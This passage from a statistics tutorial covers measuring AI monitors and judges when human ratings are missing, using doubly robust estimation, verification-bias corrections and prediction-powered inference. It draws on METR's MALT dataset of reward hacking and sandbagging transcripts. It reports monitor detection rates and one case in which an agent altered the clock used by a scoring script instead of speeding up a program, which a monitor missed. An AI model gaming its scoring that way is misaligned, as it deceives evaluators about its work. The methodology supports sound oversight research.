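A deliberately bad prediction, 15.625% for every transcript regardless of length, shows how the correction works. For the 560 rated short transcripts, this prediction gives 87.5 deceptive ones, but there are 56, so the errors add up to −31.5. For the 240 rated long transcripts, it gives 37.5, but there are 69, so the errors add up to +31.5. Weighting these totals by 1.071 and 1.667 gives −33.75 and +52.5, a net correction of 18.75 transcripts in 1,000, or 1.875 percentage points. Adding this to the average prediction of 15.625% gives an estimate of 17.5%.

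The estimate is also protected when the predictions are right but the weights are wrong. If the developer wrongly gives every rated transcript a weight of 1.25 but predicts 10% for short transcripts and 28.75% for long ones, the average prediction is already 17.5%. The prediction errors add up to zero within each length, so the wrong weights don't change the estimate.

| Predicted deception rate | Correct weights | Same weight for all |
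|---|---|---|
| 10% for short, 28.75% for long | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 15.6% for all | 17.5% | 15.6% |

If both are wrong, the estimate can be as bad as no adjustment. The bias is the average over all items of

(π − π̂)(μ − μ̂) / π̂

where π and μ are the true values. Because the formula multiplies the two errors together, small errors in both leave a much smaller bias, which is why analysts can use flexible machine-learning models that are only approximately right. They normally fit these models on one part of the data and apply them to another, so that the models do not simply memorise the ratings they are meant to predict.

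### When both models are wrong

In practice, both models are usually at least slightly wrong, and statisticians have disagreed about how much the double protection is then worth. Bang and Robins recommended routine use of the estimator in 2005 because it gives an analyst two chances of being nearly right. Kang and Schafer quoted this recommendation and tested it by simulating data in which half the outcomes were missing and the analyst saw only distorted versions of the relevant variables. The resulting models were wrong but looked plausible. In one sample, the outcome model explained 81% of the variation and showed no obvious problems.

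In Kang and Schafer's simulation, weighting alone was biased and far less precise when its model was wrong. Many doubly robust methods did better than weighting, but none improved on predicting the missing values by regression. Kang and Schafer concluded that, at least in some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one". They noted that the simulation did not represent every missing-data problem, though its models had flaws that analysts could easily overlook.

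Zeng and colleagues got a similar result when they used straight-line models for a curved relationship. The table below shows the mean squared error for a quantity whose true average was 5, with 10,000 observations in groups of 100.

| Which model was wrong | Prediction alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Response probabilities | 0.056 | 2.70 | 0.056 |
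| Predictions | 2.04 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Both | 2.06 | 2.69 | 2.58 |

The doubly robust estimator was almost unaffected when one of its two models was bad. When both were bad, it did worse than prediction alone because the bad weights added further errors. It is still a sensible default when the analyst cannot tell which model is more reliable, provided that no response probability is close to zero.

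The estimator is safest when the developer controls the response probabilities. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a design in which an AI judge rates every item and people rate a subsample. If the developer picks the subsample at random and people rate every item in it, the developer knows the correct weights. A poor AI judge then makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

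Response probabilities can also depend on who the raters are. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) considers raters who opt out of sensitive content or fail attention checks, and who may also differ from the people whose opinion matters. For example, young crowdworkers' ratings of a healthcare chatbot may not reflect what older users think of it. The method uses weights to correct for both missing ratings and unrepresentative raters, and its predictions use ratings from a language model told to answer as a person with particular characteristics. By contrast, standard prediction-powered inference, another way to combine AI and human ratings, assumes that human ratings are missing completely at random. When the recorded features include the text itself, hardly any two items are alike, and dividing by estimated probabilities can give very unstable results.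 Guerdan and colleagues therefore train a model to learn the weights directly.

### Ratings grouped by user or conversation

The methods so far correct the estimate, but the standard error can still be wrong if the ratings are related. One user may ask a chatbot ten similar questions and give ten similar scores. Messages in the same conversation also tend to resemble each other. Zeng and colleagues treat each user or conversation as a cluster. They assume ratings in different clusters are independent, but they allow any relationship between ratings within a cluster.

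To allow for this, they use a cluster-robust variance. Let φ̂ᵢ be item i's contribution to the doubly robust estimate, meaning the expression in square brackets in the formula above. For clusters numbered g, each with n_g items, the variance of the estimate θ̂ is

(1/n²) [ Σ_g (Σ_{i in g} φ̂ᵢ)² − θ̂² Σ_g n_g² ]

The usual formula squares each item's deviation from the average and then adds the squares, whereas the cluster-robust formula adds the deviations within each cluster before squaring. If four ratings from one user all lie one point above average, the usual formula gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, while adding first gives 4² = 16. When the deviations within a cluster are unrelated, they tend to cancel, so the two formulas give similar answers.

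If the 1,000 transcripts in the running example came from 100 users with ten each, and contributions from the same user had a correlation of 0.2, a standard survey formula would multiply the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, making the confidence interval about 67% wider. If all ten transcripts from each user were identical, the developer would effectively have 100 observations.

Zeng and colleagues proved that the doubly robust estimator works under this kind of dependence, even when clusters grow with the dataset, as long as no single cluster becomes too large relative to the total. In simulations with 10,000 observations, cluster-robust 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals that ignored the clusters contained it less often.

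They then tested the method on the rated chat messages described in the first section, which come from the OpenAssistant Conversations dataset. Each conversation is a tree, because a message can have several alternative replies. After cleaning, the dataset had 9,808 trees with 81,937 messages. They treated each tree as a cluster. The recorded features were the conversation's language, whether the message came from the user or the assistant, and a numerical representation of its text.

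In this test, the researchers simulated missing ratings by hiding some of the human scores, using a logistic model with randomly chosen coefficients, so they could compare each estimate with the true average. The doubly robust estimates were closer to the truth than the plain averages. For humour, the confidence interval that ignored clusters still missed the true average, but the cluster-robust interval contained it.

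In a second version, the chance that a score was missing depended on the conversation up to that message. This could easily happen in practice, since a user who has received three bad answers may not rate the fourth. Adjusting for the conversation history brought the estimates closer to the truth for quality, humour and toxicity. Allowing for clusters made the confidence intervals at least 10% wider. The researchers calculated these intervals by repeatedly resampling the data while preserving the cluster structure, which took about 20 hours per score on a 12-core computer.

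The test is good evidence that the method can handle real text and real ratings when its assumptions hold. But the researchers created the gaps from recorded features, so the scores were missing at random by design. Real users may skip a message for reasons nobody recorded, and the test cannot show how the method would perform in that case.

### Language models as imputers

Language models can predict how people answer questions, so they might also fill in missing answers. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) compared them with standard methods on more than five million imputed survey answers in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*. The main comparison used 140 questions from the American Trends Panel, a Pew Research Center survey of US adults. For each question, they took 500 respondents, hid half of the answers, imputed them, and estimated how strongly the answers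 were related to political ideology. They then compared this estimate with the one from all respondents with complete data.

Language models did best when the prompt included the answers of similar respondents and asked for a probability for each possible answer. The researchers then drew the imputed answers from these probabilities. The table below shows how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Whether an answer was missing depended on the respondent's recorded ideology in the middle column and on the hidden answer itself in the last column.

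| Method | Missing completely at random | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-case analysis | 96% | 91% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 76% | 65% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 similar respondents | 91% | 88% | 88% |
| Multiple imputation by predictive mean matching | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| Multiple imputation by decision trees | 80% | 85% | 73% |

With 100 examples, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had about the same typical error as predictive mean matching. Its intervals were narrower but contained the true value less often. It took about 15 minutes per question on specialised chips, while the statistical methods took a few seconds on ordinary computers. The study tested only models with up to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. The last column describes difficult cases, because the researchers deliberately chose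 questions that were hard to analyse when missingness depended on the answer.

The language models' performance varied with the topic. Across the 14 waves of the survey, coverage (the share of intervals that contained the true value) never fell below 86% for predictive mean matching, but it fell to 76% for gpt-oss-120b and 50% for a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both models did worst on the waves about race and about gender and leadership. For a question about how being ambitious affects a woman's chances of getting a top business job, the smaller model's intervals contained the true value in 19 of 100 repetitions with answers missing completely at random, compared with 93 for predictive mean matching. A language model might impute ratings well for deception about software but badly for deception about politics, so a developer should check it separately on rated transcripts from each topic.

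### Why the most accurate predictions can be the wrong ones

The imputation method that most often predicts the right answer can give the wrong overall rate. In the running example, if 50 of the 200 unrated transcripts are deceptive, filling every gap with "no" is right 75% of the time but gives an overall rate of 12.5%, when the correct rate is 17.5%. Drawing "yes" at random, with probability 10% for short transcripts and 28.75% for long ones, is right only about 64% of the time but gives the correct rate on average.

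Holtdirk and colleagues found the same problem in their data. Imputation by decision trees had the highest macro-F1 when answers were missing at random or completely at random. Macro-F1 measures correct predictions, giving each possible answer equal weight. But the method's confidence intervals were among the less reliable, as the table shows.

They also ranked ten imputation methods by how well each predicted the hidden answers and by the error in the final result. When answers were missing at random, the ranking by macro-F1 had a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking by error. For a measure of how closely the imputed answers matched the true distribution, the correlation was 0.90. When answers were missing not at random, these correlations fell to 0.01 and 0.08. Simple accuracy correlated weakly with error in both cases (0.26 and −0.19). With only ten methods, none of these figures is precise,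 but the fall in the first two is large. When missingness depends on the answer, methods that learn from the observed answers reproduce their distorted distribution. The language models given no examples avoided this and matched the true distribution best, but they preserved the relation with ideology poorly.

Asking a language model the same question several times does not prevent false certainty either. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, compares repeated answers to multiple imputations, since both should vary more when more information is missing. He asked GPT-4o mini 400 questions about short passages, ten times each, and gradually removed the passages. For 41 of the questions, the model was always right with the full passage but gave the same wrong answer every time without it. For example, when asked what "AFC" stands for in a question about American football, it consistently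 referred to Asian football. In Rubin's rule, ten identical answers would make B zero, so the analyst would add no uncertainty for a rating that the model had got wrong.

Holtdirk and colleagues recommend established methods such as predictive mean matching as the default. A developer with missing ratings should probably use a language model's prediction as one feature in such a method, which can correct it using the human ratings, rather than substitute it directly for the missing rating.

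## When a machine rates everything and people rate only part

Many developers rate every transcript with an AI judge or a monitor (a system that scores transcripts for one kind of behaviour), but ask people to review only some of them. Most transcripts then have no human rating, but unlike the time-outs in the running example, these gaps are largely the developer's choice. The developer can therefore know each transcript's chance of review instead of estimating it, which makes unbiased results possible even when people review very few. But the results can be badly wrong if the analysis ignores how the developer chose which transcripts people would review.

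### Verification bias

Suppose a developer has a separate set of 10,000 transcripts, 200 of which show the behaviour of interest. A monitor has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 5%, so it flags 140 of the 200 real cases and 490 of the other 9,800 transcripts. People review all 630 flagged transcripts and a random 937 of the 9,370 unflagged ones, or one in ten, and find 6 more cases. (Assume that the reviewers are always right.)

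| | Real cases | Not cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all reviewed | 140 | 490 | 630 |
| Unflagged, reviewed | 6 | 931 | 937 |
| Unflagged, reviewed, times ten | 60 | 9,310 | 9,370 |

If the developer counts only reviewed transcripts, the monitor appears to have a true positive rate of 140/146, or 95.9%, and a false positive rate of 490/1,421, or 34.5%. Both estimates are far too high because the reviewed set contains every flagged transcript but only a tenth of the unflagged ones. Diagnostic researchers call this verification bias, which arises when patients who test positive are more likely than others to get the reference standard, such as a biopsy.

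Giving each reviewed unflagged transcript a weight of ten corrects both rates. The true positive rate is then 140/200, or 70%, and the false positive rate is 490/9,800, or 5%.

Calling every unreviewed transcript benign does not solve the problem. The developer would report 146 cases in 10,000, a rate of 1.46% instead of 2%. The false positive rate would look about right, at 490/9,854, but the true positive rate would still be 95.9% because the 54 cases that nobody reviewed would count as benign.

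Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It takes the share of real cases among reviewed items with each test result and applies it to all items with that result. With P(flag) for the share of items that the monitor flags, and P(case | flag) for the share of flagged items that are real cases,

true positive rate = P(flag) P(case | flag) / [P(flag) P(case | flag) + P(no flag) P(case | no flag)]

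In the example, this is 0.063 × 0.222 divided by (0.063 × 0.222 + 0.937 × 0.0064), or 70%. The correction is valid only if reviews are missing at random, given the flag.

Medical researchers use almost the same design when they search health records with an algorithm to find patients with a certain condition. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients. Researchers check the charts of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged patients, and find the condition in 49 of the flagged patients and 3 of the others. Correcting the true positive rate lowers it from 94.2% to 62.0%.

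Reviewing flagged patients more often helps when few patients have the condition. If 2% have it, a random sample of 500 will contain only about ten of them. If the algorithm finds nine of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate runs from 60% to nearly 100%. The share of flags that are right needs no correction for oversampling flagged patients, since it involves only those patients, but Bhasin and colleagues warn that F1 scores do.

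Weighting and multiple imputation can also correct verification bias. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, simulated tests in which 80% of people with a positive result and 40% of those with a negative one got the reference standard. They proposed two more methods, which redraw a full-sized dataset from the weighted reviewed records. These performed about as well as the established methods. The choice of method probably matters less than their shared assumption that reviews are missing at random given the test result.

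### Too few missed cases

The correction can be unbiased and still be very imprecise. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagine 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. The true positive rate is 91% before correction and 57% after. But if those 40 biopsies had found 2 cancers instead of 5, the corrected rate would be 77%. With 1 it would be 87%, and with none 100%.

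The monitor example has the same weakness because its corrected rate depends on 6 missed cases. Another random sample of 937 could easily contain 3 or 10 missed cases, which would give a true positive rate of 82% or 58%. The 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate runs from about 52% to 86%. The false positive rate would stay at 5.0% because it depends on thousands of transcripts.

Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom got the reference standard. The corrected estimates were on average close to the true AUC of 0.75, but 95% of them fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of 100 people who all got the reference standard would be about as precise. In a published study of a cervical cancer test in 435 people, the corrected true positive rate was 100% because the researchers found no missed cases, but one missed case would have reduced it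 to 70%.

A developer who wants to know what a monitor misses has to review many unflagged transcripts. If the monitor gives scores, it may help to review more of the transcripts just below the flagging threshold, where missed cases are probably more common, and to weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Stahlmann and colleagues report that multiple imputation has proved more robust than correction formulas when samples are small or most items lack a reference standard.

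### When more than the flag decides what people review

Developers often look for missed cases by searching the unflagged transcripts for suspicious words. This is a good way to find examples, but it can distort the correction if the results are pooled with those from a random sample. Suppose a keyword search picks out 100 of the 9,370 unflagged transcripts, and 30 of them are real cases. A random tenth of the remaining 9,270 contains 3 more. Pooling the two groups gives 33 cases in 1,027 transcripts, which suggests about 301 missed cases among all the unflagged transcripts and a true positive rate of 32% for the monitor. Scaling up only the random sample gives 30 + 3 × 10 = 60 missed cases and the correct rate of 70%.

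*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes this problem in medicine. When doctors refer patients for the reference standard partly because of information other than the test result, even the estimated share of positive results that are correct becomes biased. The solution is to record that information and use it in the correction. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the Begg and Greenes method to three screening tests that together determine who gets the reference standard. With two monitors, a developer would sort transcripts into four groups (flagged by both, by neither, by only the first, or by only the second) and estimate the share of cases in each.

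People must review some items in every group. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid nodules, found that partial verification was the most frequent source of bias. Most studies had confirmed diagnoses only for nodules that surgeons removed, and left out those that doctors kept under observation. AI systems trained and tested on such patients probably look better than they would in ordinary use.

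Flagged and unflagged transcripts should also get the same kind of review. If experts review the flagged ones and less careful raters review the rest, the result may have what Stahlmann and colleagues call differential verification bias. In the monitor example, raters who overlooked half of the cases the monitor missed would find 3 instead of 6, and the true positive rate would appear to be 82%. In other studies the bias can go the other way.

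### Presumed labels in MALT

Most transcripts in MALT, a public dataset METR released in October 2025, have only a presumed label. The dataset contains 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks, labelled for behaviours that could undermine an evaluation, such as reward hacking (exploiting a task in an unintended way) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). METR staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 transcripts and found such behaviour in 1,676 and none in 1,014. METR presumes that the other 8,229 are benign but expects about 6% of these labels, or about 494, to be wrong.

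The known cases make up 15% of the dataset, and adding the expected hidden ones gives 20%. Neither figure measures how often models misbehave, because researchers had instructed the models to misbehave in about 1,500 of the transcripts and found many of the natural examples by looking into anomalous scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit". METR warns that the label frequencies are not a meaningful measure of the base rate.

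The hidden cases would also distort a monitor's measured false positive rate. Suppose a monitor flags 87% of real cases and 5% of benign transcripts. If someone tested it on the 8,229 presumed benign ones, it would flag about 430 of the 494 hidden cases and 387 of the 7,735 truly benign transcripts. The measured false positive rate would be 817/8,229, or 9.9%, almost twice the true rate. In general, with h for the share of hidden cases,

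measured false positive rate = (1 − h) × true false positive rate + h × true positive rate

The distortion is worse for better monitors. One with the same true positive rate that wrongly flagged only 1% of benign transcripts would have a measured rate of 6.2%. And if another monitor flagged 5% of benign transcripts but only half of the hidden cases, its measured rate would be 7.7%, so it would look better than the one that caught 87%. (The hidden cases may be unusually subtle, in which case monitors would flag fewer of them and the distortion would be smaller.)

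METR avoids this problem by testing monitors only on the reviewed transcripts. With the false positive rate fixed at 5%, the best monitors had a true positive rate of 87% for reward hacking and 78% for sandbagging. Monitors may detect less in real use, because many of the prompted examples are obvious. The share of flags that are correct would certainly differ, because it depends on how common misbehaviour is. A monitor with a true positive rate of 87% and a false positive rate of 5% would be right in 97% of its flags if 62% of transcripts showed misbehaviour, as in the reviewed part of MALT, but in only 26% if 2% did.

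METR's monitors have missed some reward hacking, which is also a reason to review some unflagged transcripts. In one case, an agent had to make a program run faster and instead altered the clock that the scoring script would use. The monitor gave this transcript a suspicion score of 0 out of 10. During an evaluation of GPT-5, METR also used other methods to find a few obvious cases of reward hacking that its monitors had failed to flag.

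### Prediction-powered inference

Weighting by the flag corrects a monitor's error rates. To estimate how common a behaviour is, a developer can also use the AI judge's ratings directly and let the human reviews correct them. This method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. With fᵢ for the judge's rating of item i, Yᵢ for the human rating, N for the number of items and n for the number that people review, the estimate of a mean is

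(1/N) Σ fᵢ (all items) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) (reviewed items)

Suppose an AI judge labels 22% of 10,000 transcripts deceptive, and people review a random 500 of them. In this sample, the judge labels 112 deceptive and people label 87. They disagree on 49 transcripts, 37 that only the judge labels deceptive and 12 that only people do. The human rate minus the judge's rate is (12 − 37)/500, or −5 percentage points, so the estimate for all 10,000 is 22% − 5 points = 17%.

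The judge's 22% average can be far off without biasing the result. If a harsher judge raised that average by ten points, the gap on a random sample would also grow by about ten points, and the two changes would cancel. A judge that called every transcript deceptive would average 100% with a gap of −82.6 points, giving 17.4%, the same as the human reviews alone. This works because people review a random sample, so the judge's average error there is an unbiased estimate of its average error across all transcripts.

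The judge's quality does affect precision. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when people review only a small share of the items, the method is more precise than human reviews alone only if the variance of the judge's ratings is less than twice their covariance with the human ratings. A poor judge can therefore make the estimate less precise. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's ratings by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the estimate's variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. In the example, the best weight is about 0.64.

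| Method | Estimated rate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 22.0% | 0.4 |
| 500 human reviews alone | 17.4% | 1.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 17.0% | 1.4 |
| PPI++ | 17.1% | 1.2 |

The judge's small standard error is misleading because it measures only random variation and takes no account of the five-point bias.

Prediction-powered inference is a special case of the doubly robust estimator from the previous section, in which the judge supplies the predictions and every item has the same response probability, n/N. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula to estimate means and call it the "difference estimator". But Song and colleagues point out that the original version of prediction-powered inference lacks the double protection, because it assumes that human ratings are missing completely at random.

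In the monitor example, leaving out the weights produces an impossible rate. The monitor flags 6.3% of the 10,000 transcripts, and on the 1,567 reviewed ones it makes 490 false alarms and misses 6 cases. The unweighted correction is (6 − 490)/1,567, or −30.9 percentage points, which gives a rate of −24.6%. Giving each reviewed unflagged transcript a weight of ten changes the correction to (60 − 490)/10,000, or −4.3 points, which gives the correct rate of 2%.

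### Why agreement with people is not enough

Researchers often check an AI judge against a few human ratings, report good agreement and then analyse the judge's scores alone. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this practice by simulating comparisons with no real difference. For scores on a rating scale, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement between judge and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no ratings, higher agreement reduced the risk, but with a kappa of 0.81 about 37% of tests could still produce a false finding.

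The likely reason is that a consistent judge also has consistent biases. If it scores long answers slightly too high and one model writes longer answers than another, little random noise hides the resulting difference in their scores. Arawjo therefore recommends correcting the judge's scores with human ratings, however good the agreement looks.

Developers should also adjust the judge's instructions on separate data. If they keep changing the prompt until the judge agrees with the reviewed items, its errors on those items will be smaller than elsewhere, and the correction will be too weak. Song and colleagues showed a similar problem with housing data. When they trained the prediction model partly on records they later used for the correction, some of the 90% confidence intervals contained the true value only about half the time. With separate training data, coverage was close to 90%.

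Perfect agreement on a small sample can also hide uncertainty. If the judge and humans agree on all 30 reviewed items, the formula adds no uncertainty for errors that a larger sample might reveal. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the reviewed set for each model under comparison, and disclosing this. The judge's rating is too high on one item and too low on the other, each by the smallest possible amount.

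### How many human reviews

The benefit of an AI judge depends on R², the squared correlation between its ratings and the human ones. When the judge's ratings get the best weight, n human reviews among N judged items are worth about as much as

n / [1 − R²(1 − n/N)]

human reviews without a judge. In the example above, R² is about 0.49, so the 500 reviews are worth about 940.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* uses the same relationship to plan a study. A developer who would need n* human ratings without a judge needs N(1 − R²)/(N/n* − R²) with one. The following table gives the results for n* = 200.

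| R² | 400 items judged | 2,000 items judged | Unlimited items judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.4 | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

The last column, n*(1 − R²), is a minimum that no number of machine ratings can lower. A better judge therefore saves much more human work than a larger set of judged items. *The RAT* (2026), which presents a statistical model for evaluating systems that look up documents before they answer, tested adding GPT-4o mini's ratings to 200 human-rated samples. The judge often gave false positives, and the paper concludes that large numbers of the judge's ratings could not replace even a modest amount of human annotation.

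As a rule of thumb, Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings for each model or condition and an R² of at least 0.4, which makes each human rating about as informative as one and a half ratings without the judge. Below an R² of about 0.2, the judge is hardly worth using. Song and colleagues cite a lower threshold for any gain at all. For normally distributed data, PPI++ beats human ratings alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human ratings. That threshold is 0.19 for 30 ratings (an R² of about 0.04) and 0.28 for 15 (about 0.08).

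The main risk in planning is overestimating R². If a developer expects 0.7, reviews 65 of 2,000 items and then finds R² is 0.4, those reviews will be worth about 106 ratings instead of 200. A pilot study can easily overestimate R² if it is small or uses unusually clear transcripts, so it is sensible to plan with a lower value than the pilot's estimate.

### Choosing which items people review

Reviewing a random sample is simplest, but the developer can often get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews by concentrating on items where the judge is likely to be wrong. The estimate stays unbiased as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of review and the analysis weights the reviews to account for those chances. For a simple rate, the best chance of review for each item is proportional to the size of the error the developer expects from the judge on it. The monitor example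 does something similar. Its 1,567 reviews estimate the rate of the behaviour with a standard error of about 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.32 for a plain random sample of the same size.

Having people rate a larger share of the items that the judge predicts badly can save only a few ratings. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives an example with 1,000 items, where a judge predicts human ratings well in one half (R² = 0.8) and badly in the other (R² = 0.3). The design that needs the fewest human ratings for a given precision uses 33 items from the easy half and 61 from the hard half, or 94 in total. Sampling both halves at the same rate would take about 101. Concentrating on the easy half takes 195, with 150 easy items and 45 hard ones.

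Researchers can reduce the number of annotations further when items differ more. Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Causal Annotations*, studied outreach to homeless people, where experts had to read caseworkers' notes to see whether clients were making progress. In their method, experts first annotate a random batch. The method uses that batch to learn which records are hardest to predict, and then chooses the next batch. Across simulated and real datasets, it needed 43% to 91% fewer annotations than random selection to produce confidence intervals of the same width. Language models without further training recorded too little progress, so the researchers could not have relied on them alone.

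Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, tested targeted review by estimating how much of $126.4 billion in private grants to US colleges and universities was for research, based on 121,070 short descriptions in tax filings. A rule-based classifier and three language models labelled every description, and people labelled a sample of 651. The totals from eight sets of machine predictions ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion, but after correction with the human labels they were all within $0.4 billion of each other. The corrected totals all rely on the same human labels, so their agreement does not show that the labels are right. Using different human readers changed the total by up to $3.93 billion.

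With a budget of 100 human labels, a two-stage rule reduced the typical error in the total by 42% compared with choosing descriptions in proportion to the money involved. The first labels showed where the predictions were unreliable, and the second stage favoured descriptions with both a lot of money and a large expected error. The gain fell to between 9% and 36% when Koomullil used an individual reader or the majority of readers as the reference standard. When the predictions were poorly calibrated (a stated 90% chance did not mean 90%), the two-stage rule did worse than choosing by money alone.

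Targeted review also failed when some items had almost no chance of selection, because the confidence intervals were too narrow. For example, suppose an AI judge rates a certain kind of subtle lie as honest with high confidence, and the developer gives such transcripts a 0.1% chance of review. Most samples will contain none of them, so the developer will see no sign of the error. When a sample does contain one, its weight will be 1,000, and in a set of 10,000 it will raise the estimated rate by ten percentage points. A minimum probability of 5% would limit the weight to 20 and the increase to 0.2 points.

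*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) offers a further safeguard. The method adjusts any proposed set of review probabilities, aiming for an estimate with no more variance than either the original set or plain random review would give.

Some developers run several AI judges and send people only the items on which the judges disagree. Nobody then reviews the mistakes that all the judges share, which can be common. In Koomullil's sample, all three language models differed from the human label on 3.8% of the descriptions, when 0.2% would be expected if their errors were independent. People also need to review a random sample of the items on which every judge agrees.

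But predictions are likely to add little if the sampling already uses the same information. Koomullil's predictions reduced the variance by a factor of seven under plain random sampling. They narrowed the confidence interval by only 3% in the actual sample, which had already sorted descriptions by how the machines voted.

A budget can also cover both full ratings and cheaper comparisons. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers a design in which two AI models each score an item and a person either gives the true score or says which of the two scores is closer to it. Comparisons can be worth including if they are cheap enough, but without a meaningful share of full ratings, the estimate does not approach the truth as the data grow. For example, if both models score a reply's politeness too high, knowing which score is closer does not show how polite the reply is.

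### Keeping the human ratings independent

All these corrections depend on people finding the judge's errors, but reviewers who can see the judge's answer may accept it without checking. Diagnostic researchers call this incorporation bias when it happens with a test result. Stahlmann and colleagues warn that this bias can make a test look more accurate than it is, and they advise hiding the result from expert panels.

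Prediction-powered inference gives biased estimates when reviewers accept the judge's errors. In the earlier example, the judge's average was 22% and the gap was −5 percentage points. If reviewers noticed only 60% of the judge's errors of each kind and accepted the rest, the gap would shrink to −3 points and the estimate would be 19% instead of 17%. More reviews would not bring it closer to 17%.

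Reviewers sometimes need to see the judge's answer, for example because it points to the relevant passage in a long transcript. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes planting some items that the AI assistant deliberately mislabels. The share of these that reviewers correct shows how carefully they are checking, although planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones.

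### When labelling depends on the outcome

Even if a developer chooses items for review at random, the rated items may not be a random sample, because reviewers may skip some. If the behaviour being rated makes a skip more likely, the human ratings are missing not at random, and the known selection probabilities no longer equal the probabilities that items are rated.

Song and colleagues tested this situation on 46,418 housing observations with both true prices and prices predicted from satellite images. They hid most of the true prices but made expensive homes 2, 5 or 10 times as likely as others to keep theirs. They then estimated how price was related to income, night-time light and road length, both from the labelled homes alone and with five prediction-powered methods. Every method gave biased results, and the bias generally grew as expensive homes became more overrepresented. A few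 estimates came close to the truth, but only by chance.

An AI judge may still reduce the bias. Suppose 17% of transcripts are deceptive and the judge flags 22%. Its false alarms make up 7.5% of all transcripts, and the deceptive ones it misses make up 2.5%. Reviewers rate every honest transcript in their random sample but only half of the deceptive ones. The human ratings alone would give a rate of 9.3%, and prediction-powered inference would give 15.2%. Arawjo found in simulations that corrected tests were still worthwhile overall when such gaps occurred, and recommends disclosing the problem. For comparisons between models, the most robust tests in those simulations used human ratings of the same items for every model.

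## When missingness depends on the rating itself

Weighting, imputation and prediction-powered inference can all give the wrong rate if raters skip transcripts because of what the ratings would have been. With Y = 1 for a transcript that is deceptive and R = 1 for one that has a rating, the overall rate is

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = 1) P(R = 1) + P(Y = 1 | R = 0) P(R = 0)

The running example gives three of the four terms on the right: 15.6% of the rated transcripts are deceptive, 80% of all transcripts are rated and 20% are not. The fourth is the rate of deception among the unrated transcripts, which we can't calculate from the dataset because those transcripts have no ratings. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) ranks language models by people's choices between answers. It notes that if those choices affect which ones are missing, "no method can guarantee unbiased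 estimation" without further assumptions or information.

### Worst-case bounds

The missing term must lie between 0 and 1. If none of the 200 unrated transcripts is deceptive, the overall rate is 12.5%, and if all of them are, it is 32.5%. These limits are called worst-case bounds. (They accept the majority vote on disputed transcripts. The range of 6.5% to 41.5% in the first section left those open as well.)

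Manski (2026) points out in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the width of the bounds equals the share of missing outcomes, here 20 percentage points. If the developer collected a million transcripts and raters again left a fifth unrated, the bounds would be just as wide.

This uncertainty is often much larger than sampling error. *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) uses a survey that had tried to follow 6,812 young Americans since 1979. In 1991 it had the employment status of 5,556 of them, and 78% of those had a job. The bounds for the whole group ran from about 64% to 82%, while sampling error moved each end by only about one point. The survey's own weights gave an estimate of 79.6%. That estimate is right only if 86.7% of the nonrespondents had jobs, but other researchers had found lower employment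 among people who dropped out. Any estimate can be checked this way. In the running example, a rate of 17.5% implies that 25% of the unrated transcripts are deceptive, and the developer can ask whether that is believable.

Statisticians have often found such bounds too wide to be useful. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed them in 1954 for the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour, but Cochran later played the idea down for this reason. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) responds to the criticism that the bounds are "nihilistic" by arguing that they are appropriate when researchers know little about why data are missing.

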